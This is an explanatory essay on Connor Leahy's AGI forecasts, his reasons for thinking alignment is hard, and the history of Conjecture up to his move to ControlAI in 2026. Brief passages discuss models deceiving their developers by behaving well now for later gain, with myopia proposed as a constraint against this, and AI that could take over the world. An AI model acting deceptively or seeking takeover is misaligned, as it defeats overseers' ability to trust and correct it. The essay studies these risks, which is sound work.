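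However, a forecast can be right even if you will probably raise it. Suppose your forecast is 20%, and there is an 80% chance that next year's models will impress you and raise it to 24%, and a 20% chance that they will disappoint you and cut it to 4%. The average is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%, so your present forecast is right. If the odds of an upward move were the same every year, you would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of raising it four years in a row. A run of surprises like Leahy's is therefore only weak evidence that his earlier forecasts were too cautious.

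Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, spent about five minutes of his own Inside View episode arguing against Leahy's idea, then discussed why the AGI forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had dropped twice. The uneven bet in the second example is the simplest reason to agree with Lawsen. The rule also gives no way to work out how far "all the way" is. Moving all the way means moving to the average of your future forecasts, which you have to estimate from the same limited evidence.

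Leahy's reactions suggest that in 2019 he still expected too little progress. If he had fully allowed for fast progress then, slow progress should later have surprised him about as much as fast progress did. But GPT-3 astonished him in 2020, and in July 2021 he told Rutt that the progress of the previous two years "just blows me away".

Other forecasters have lengthened their timelines. Curtis Huebner of EleutherAI told Trazzi in his 2023 episode that his median date for AGI was about 2028, a year later than it used to be. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded a video explaining why many experts had longer timelines than a year earlier, but by the time he published it, opinion was swinging back towards short ones.

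### Two critics on the same podcast

Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, and Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, appeared on The Inside View shortly before Leahy's second interview. Millière came to argue against what he calls scaling maximalism, the belief that scale is all AI needs. His discussion with Trazzi included lifelong learning, performance on problems unlike the training data, and compositionality.

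Compositionality is the ability to build new meanings from familiar parts. A person who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary", and knows who loves whom in each. Image generators in 2022 were bad at this, and often swapped the colours when someone asked for a red cube on a blue one. Scaling laws don't show whether larger models will overcome the problem, because a model can have a very low average loss on ordinary text while failing on unusual combinations. Lifelong learning is a separate difficulty, because a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it doesn't gain experience on the job as a person does. Leahy had partly conceded this when he told Rutt that models needed a long-term memory.

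Richards's objection was more basic. He argued that AGI is not a coherent concept and that nobody can build a truly general AI. A system that learns some kinds of problem quickly does so by making assumptions, and these will slow it down on other kinds. Humans, for example, are good at recognising faces but terrible at multiplying long numbers. Richards called scale "something you need", but he thought the "bitter lesson" was only half true. That lesson, from the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is that general methods with plenty of computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge.

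On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Leahy answered a similar objection from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. As Leahy recalled it, LeCun had argued that no single system can do everything. Leahy replied that a system doesn't need to, provided it can invent the specialised tool it lacks. This answers the charge of incoherence well, and it fits how people cope with long multiplication.

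It does not address Leahy's second disagreement with Richards, who denied that there is any threshold at which AI becomes intelligent. Leahy expected sudden jumps like the one he saw between chimpanzees and humans. If Richards is right, AGI will not arrive in any particular year, and people will keep arguing about whether it has arrived.

Leahy also relied on intuition. According to one listener's notes on the 2022 interview, he suggested imagining a horror film whose characters have just seen GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, and asking when the audience would wonder why nobody was screaming. A reader of the notes replied that audiences in the 1970s might have screamed at SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and move blocks in a simulated world. SHRDLU was very impressive at the time, but it led to nothing comparable for decades.

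### The forecast in late 2026

As of December 2026, the five-year period Conjecture planned for in July 2022 has seven months left. Leahy's 30% forecast from January 2023 runs out in January 2027 if he meant four years, or January 2028 if he meant five.

He was largely right about the obstacles. Google announced a model with a million-token context window in February 2024. Developers also made a lot of progress on planning, mostly without a separate planner. They trained models to write out their reasoning before answering and gave them tools, so a model can write a plan, carry out a step and revise the plan. This took new ideas as well as scale, which fits Leahy's view that two to five insights were missing better than the view that scale was enough.

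The results have quickly changed some experts' minds. According to Wiblin, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, but two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin thinks that the evidence for acceleration is impressive but less decisive than it looks, and that models still struggle with complex real-world tasks.

People also mean different things when they say how far away AGI is. In *My AI Opinions*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates the date when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from the date when it does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years. One of Wiblin's guests this year defines it as AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science. His median is 2038, though he can't rule out that it is nine months away.

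| What counts as AGI | Has it arrived by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Can learn almost any task with reasonable effort (Leahy's looser definition) | Yes for most office work, and Leahy would say since 2020 |
| Invents AlphaFold when it meets protein folding (Leahy's stricter definition) | Partly |
| Could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Probably not, if real-world tasks are still a serious weakness |
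| Actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | No |
| Could take over the world and at least double the pace of science | No |

Leahy's forecast depends on the second row, which is the hardest to judge. AI systems now make original discoveries, especially in mathematics, which is much closer to inventing AlphaFold than anything GPT-3 could do. But inventing AlphaFold also required finding the right data, designing a new kind of network and running experiments for years, and people still direct most research projects of that sort.

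Leahy put the chance of AGI by January 2028 at 30%, so he would not simply be wrong if it had not arrived by then. If a sceptic had put the chance at 5%, AGI's arrival by that date would favour Leahy's forecast over the sceptic's by six to one (30 to 5), while its absence would favour the sceptic's by less than one and a half to one (95 to 70).

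## Why Leahy thought alignment was hard and what Conjecture was for

Leahy's short timelines would matter much less if alignment were easy. In the 2022 interview, he said that with a hundred years "we would totally solve this", but he doubted that people could do it in five. Conjecture was his attempt to improve the odds.

### Why five years might not be enough

Leahy expected alignment to be "the kind of problem that just doesn't get solved by default". Training adjusts a model until it scores well on some task. Many goals could produce the same good score, so developers can't tell from the score whether the model is pursuing the one they intended.

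Engineers in other fields usually solve similar problems by trial and error. When a bridge collapses, they find out why and build a better one. Leahy thought this would not work for AGI, because a system powerful enough to be a proper test would also be powerful enough to do irreversible harm. "If we did a test, and it blows up, it's already too late," he told Trazzi. He also thought almost nobody was working on the problem.

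The point about testing is the most disputable. Researchers can test weaker systems, whose failures do no lasting harm, and apply what they learn to stronger ones. How much this helps depends on how gradually AI changes. A weak model may behave well only because it isn't capable of anything worse, and Leahy expected sudden jumps in ability, so he had reason to trust such tests less. But he can't have thought them useless, since Conjecture planned to learn about alignment by studying existing models.

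Leahy first told Trazzi that, unlike Yudkowsky, he thought alignment was solvable. He then corrected himself, saying that Yudkowsky also thought so but didn't expect a solution in time, and Leahy mostly agreed. He had some hope, partly because many things that baffled people for centuries look simple now. He thought a clarifying idea about neural networks might be close, though he didn't think this likely. He was also encouraged that the people building AGI were mostly reasonable. Sam Altman, for example, answered his messages on Twitter, which he would not have predicted two years earlier.

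Leahy and Trazzi discussed in 2021 whether direct work on alignment was tractable, though Trazzi's description doesn't give Leahy's answer. By 2022 Leahy thought the problem was tractable, but probably not in the time available.

### "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky's essay is about how to keep working under those conditions. He proposed that people stop aiming for survival itself and try to raise its log-odds, which he called dignity. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one point. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 points, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06. So people who think humanity is nearly doomed can still make measurable progress.

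A perfect reasoner would choose the same actions under the new goal as under the old one, because the log-odds rise whenever p rises. Leahy's defence of the essay was therefore about imperfect people.

He compared it to reward shaping, a technique for training programs that learn from rewards. A program rewarded only for winning may never win, and so never learn. Designers avoid this by giving partial credit for useful steps. Leahy thought people needed partial credit too. He contrasted this with the attitude of AI_WAIFU, an EleutherAI member who, in Leahy's view, gave no value to futures in which humanity loses. Leahy applied the idea to himself. "I expect to die. I expect this not to work out," he said, but he intended to work on great problems with his friends and enjoy it.

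He also thought that aiming for dignity would stop people from doing something terrible, such as blowing up TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Leahy thought this was a stupid idea, though a frightened person might see it as the only response that matches the stakes. In his view, anyone who found it attractive was not smart enough to choose actions by calculating their consequences, and would do more to save the world by asking what was dignified than by trying to win at any cost.

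This is good advice about violence, because a calculation that favours it is much more likely to be wrong than right. It is less helpful for the decisions Leahy faced. One reader suggested that if a plan looks bad to a lot of people, it probably is. By that standard, Leahy should have worried more about releasing GPT-J, but also about taking up alignment, which most machine learning researchers thought was odd.

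### Antimemes

Leahy thought many readers had missed Yudkowsky's point because it was an antimeme, an idea that is inherently hard to understand or remember. He said most antimemes are simply boring, but others are unwelcome truths about oneself. A psychologist, for example, can't just tell a patient what is wrong with him, because the patient's ego will reject it. Leahy explained Yudkowsky's style by saying that such ideas have to be conveyed indirectly, through fables and stories.

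According to one listener's notes, Leahy gave the same explanation for Yudkowsky's long, well-known debate with Paul Christiano, a leading and more optimistic alignment researcher. Leahy thought Christiano was trying to have a scientific conversation while Yudkowsky was trying to convey an antimeme.

A reader of the notes on LessWrong complained that Leahy kept talking about antimemes without saying what they were, and called his claim "frustratingly unfalsifiable". Another reader guessed that the antimeme was that most people are bad at reasoning from consequences. The first replied that this might fit "Death with Dignity", but that the debate with Christiano had been about how fast AI would improve. A third reader pointed out that ideas can be boring, complicated, unusual or disturbing, which are four very different obstacles.

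The first complaint is the most serious. People also reject ideas because they are false, so an argument's repeated failure to persuade is weak evidence that it is an antimeme rather than just a bad argument. Christiano was an expert who had thought about the subject for years, which makes the charitable explanation of Yudkowsky's failure less convincing.

### Why Leahy wanted a company

EleutherAI's volunteers were brilliant, but Leahy said getting anything done was like herding cats. They worked on what they enjoyed, so bugs went unfixed and nobody collected the data. This was less of a problem during the pandemic, when people had little else to do. Once they had jobs and social lives again, few wanted to come home and spend two hours debugging.

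In the autumn of 2021, when Leahy's own research at EleutherAI was stuck, Nat Friedman offered to help the group. He donated money, met Leahy for coffee in Germany and suggested that Leahy visit the San Francisco Bay Area. The trip let Leahy talk to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, and to other donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has.

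Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. According to the EA Forum, its investors included Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrej Karpathy, Arthur Breitman, Patrick and John Collison (who founded the payments company Stripe), and Sam Bankman-Fried (who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX).

Leahy said that other alignment groups took short timelines seriously, but none had fully committed to a five-year plan. A group with fifteen years could reasonably begin with theory or train a generation of students. But if there are only five, the dangerous system will probably resemble existing systems, so it makes sense to study those.

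### Interpretability, constraints and many bets

According to LessWrong, Conjecture's early research areas were new ways of thinking about large language models, interpretability that works at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment. Leahy was optimistic about interpretability, which is research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. He told Trazzi that the idea of neural networks as uninterpretable black boxes was "completely wrong", because they contain a great deal of structure that people can learn from. A year earlier, when explaining language models to Jim Rutt, he had called GPT-3 a big black box himself. His emphasis had certainly changed, though the two remarks are compatible if he meant that GPT-3 was hard to interpret rather than impossible.

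Leahy expected the first partial solutions to alignment to be constraints. Nobody can plan an economy by simulating every person in it, so planners simplify the economy until they can predict it. In his example, it is hard to predict how much food a mixed field will produce, but much easier if the farmer grows only one crop.

For a neural network, the constraint might be myopia, meaning that the network optimizes only for its immediate task. To deceive its developers, a model would usually have to behave well now for the sake of some later gain, which a myopic model would not pursue. If researchers could show that a network was myopic and that certain things never appeared in its training data, they might be able to prove that it would never deceive anyone. Leahy stressed that this example only illustrated the form a solution might take.

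Showing that the network really is myopic is hard because it requires better interpretability than anyone had in 2022. Constraints also have drawbacks. A field with one crop is easy to predict until a disease kills that crop, and a model that ignores the future may be bad at the long projects people will want AI to do.

Since nobody knew which idea would work, Leahy wanted to try many. "If you need to roll high, roll many dice," he said. If ten projects each have a 5% chance of success and fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the chance is still 5%. He therefore wanted Conjecture to differ from Redwood and Anthropic, which he thought were doing similar research in the same place. Conjecture was in London, where it could hire Europeans who couldn't move to the United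 States. It also ran an incubator, Refine, to help independent researchers develop unusual agendas.

One reader disagreed that the Californian groups were so alike, saying they shared a location but worked on quite different projects. The calculation also assumes that a project has the same chance of success with a tenth of the money. Leahy said a single LessWrong post had brought in so many good applicants that Conjecture lacked only the funds to hire them. Another reader thought time would also be a constraint, because new employees need a lot of attention from existing staff.

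### Secrecy and profit

Conjecture kept its research private unless it had decided that publication was safe. Leahy worried about infohazards, true information that can cause harm if it spreads. He thought someone trying to make a network safer or easier to understand might stumble on a simple trick that made it five times more efficient. He compared the policy to wearing a seatbelt and expected to publish most of the interpretability work eventually.

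He also wanted employees to be able to argue for secrecy without harming their careers. He had heard second-hand that safety researchers at DeepMind wanted to withhold the Chinchilla paper and met strong resistance from colleagues who wanted to publish. Any laboratory that promotes people for their papers gives them an incentive to publish.

In mid-2023, a group of anonymous critics published a long review of Conjecture that raised two objections to the policy. Leahy was the only person with access to every secret project, so his employees might not know enough to judge whether the company was making AI more dangerous. As chief executive, he could also overturn the policy. Conjecture had published the rules so that outsiders could hold it to them, which partly answers the second objection but not the first, because outsiders would know even less than the staff.

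Leahy ran Conjecture as a company because revenue would make the research less dependent on donors, growth would pay for more growth, and hiring would be easier. He thought GPT-3 had made many profitable products possible, most of them boring business software, so Conjecture could make money without advancing the state of the art. He noted with amusement that the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, advised non-profits to consider becoming companies.

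The critics doubted this would last. If Conjecture found a good product, a competitor could copy it using a better model from OpenAI. Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models itself or pay one of the companies whose work it feared. A successful product might also attract more investment to AI. The founders held most of the votes, so investors could not order them to change course, but the founders would still need those investors for the next funding round. The critics suggested handing control to an outside board if, for example, AGI seemed imminent.

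Conjecture responded by promising not to build models beyond the state of the art for its products. Its first product, a transcription tool called Verbalize, gave no reason to doubt this, since the critics thought it no more powerful than free alternatives.

### What the research produced

On 23 November 2022, four months after the interview, Conjecture (2022) published a retrospective on its first eight months. It concluded that most of its efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

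The main interpretability project dealt with polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron in a network to respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to say what any neuron is for. The team proposed studying polytopes instead, regions of the network's internal space where it behaves simply. Polytopes were less polysemantic than neurons, but Conjecture admitted that nobody could yet do anything useful with them.

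Conjecture's best-known essay, "Simulators", argued that a model like GPT-3 is best understood as a simulator that can play many characters, so a character's goals are not necessarily the model's own. The essay was popular, but Conjecture found that experienced researchers got little from it. Refine introduced its five participants to the field but did not produce the radically different agendas it was meant to. Conjecture decided not to run it again. No other organisation had publicly adopted a secrecy policy like Conjecture's.

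The company had also spent months making its research attractive to alignment donors, and regretted not going to venture capitalists earlier. FTX had filed for bankruptcy twelve days before the retrospective appeared, and its Future Fund had collapsed too. Conjecture still believed in making many bets, but its money was limited, so it chose to focus on one agenda.

Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, commented on the AI Alignment Forum copy of Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022). He appreciated that they distinguished releasing things they liked from making progress on alignment. Such candour is rare in a young company that still needs to raise money, and it makes the negative verdict more believable.

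But the verdict may have come slightly too early. Within weeks, Conjecture's researchers published work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. Each feature often has a single recognisable meaning, so the method tackles the same problem as polytopes and gives researchers something they can use. In *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026), a former Conjecture researcher recalls having "helped start the SAE boom" there. That is a participant's own assessment, but the method did become very popular.

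### Cognitive emulation and its critics

In February 2023, Leahy and Alfour announced that Conjecture was changing its main project to cognitive emulation. According to a summary preserved by Longterm Wiki, the project aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which they thought would be much easier and a useful step towards full alignment.

The idea was to make AI reason as people do. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives the example of a system that would play chess well because it thought about the game as strong human players do. A chess engine, by contrast, may find a winning move by examining millions of positions, in a way that no human could follow. If a system reasoned in human steps, people could check those steps and predict what it could not do. This was a more ambitious form of Leahy's earlier idea of constraints. Its weakness is that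 the safer system will lose to its competitors if nonhuman reasoning works better than human reasoning.

The anonymous critics thought the project extremely ambitious and complained that Conjecture was withholding the details, citing infohazards. Readers had asked for a concrete research plan and had not received one. The critics thought Conjecture's earlier research, taken together, would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, the least demanding kind of publication at a machine learning conference. They also thought the company had grown to at least 22 people before it had a promising idea, and noted that several interpretability researchers left after the change of direction.

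They also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, partly because of confidential accounts that he and Conjecture had misrepresented themselves to funders and governments. Conjecture called the review a "hit piece, whether intentional or not". It declined to answer point by point, but complained that the review contained inaccuracies, criticized strategies Conjecture had already abandoned, and described private conversations too vaguely for it to reply.

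The last complaint is fair, since no one, including Conjecture, can check an accusation without its details. The complaint about old strategies is weaker, because outsiders have little besides a young company's record to judge it by. One commenter, who considered Leahy a colleague, found the attack on his character unconvincing but agreed that only a few of Conjecture's posts had reached the expected standard. The critics may have been too hard on the sparse autoencoder work, which they mentioned only in passing.

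By then, Conjecture had dropped much of the 2022 plan. Refine had ended, the company was pursuing one agenda instead of many, and interpretability was no longer the priority. Conjecture kept its short timelines, secrecy and for-profit structure, and continued its search for constraints in its work on cognitive emulation.

### From research to campaigning

Conjecture's founders were at first dismissive of coordination, meaning agreements between laboratories or governments to slow down or share safety work. The retrospective reported that their opinion had "shifted a lot", because other laboratories were keener to cooperate than expected and many machine learning researchers had never heard a good technical case for alignment. Less than three weeks later, according to Conjecture's *Latest Articles*, Alfour debated Christiano on the main disagreements about alignment, as part of a series of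 discussions with people from other organisations.

In March 2023, Leahy signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That November, after campaigning with ControlAI for a pause, he attended the British government's AI Safety Summit. In March 2026, he announced that Conjecture was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, where he had been an adviser. ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* lists him as US Executive Director, treats Conjecture as an earlier stage of his career, and describes him as now focused on policy.

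The move follows naturally from his argument in 2022. If alignment takes decades and AGI is only years away, people can try to speed up the research or delay AGI. Conjecture tried to speed up the research and, by its own account, made little progress in the period it reviewed. A ban would provide the time that Leahy had said was missing. The aim is drastic, but ControlAI pursues it by talking to politicians, the sort of acceptable means he had recommended when he discussed "Death with Dignity".

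ControlAI reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and over 195,000 messages from citizens to their representatives. Some of the briefings came before Leahy became director, and the figure doesn't separate members from staff. ControlAI does not support measures short of a worldwide ban, such as a moratorium on data centres, because it thinks the danger remains as long as anyone can build superintelligence.
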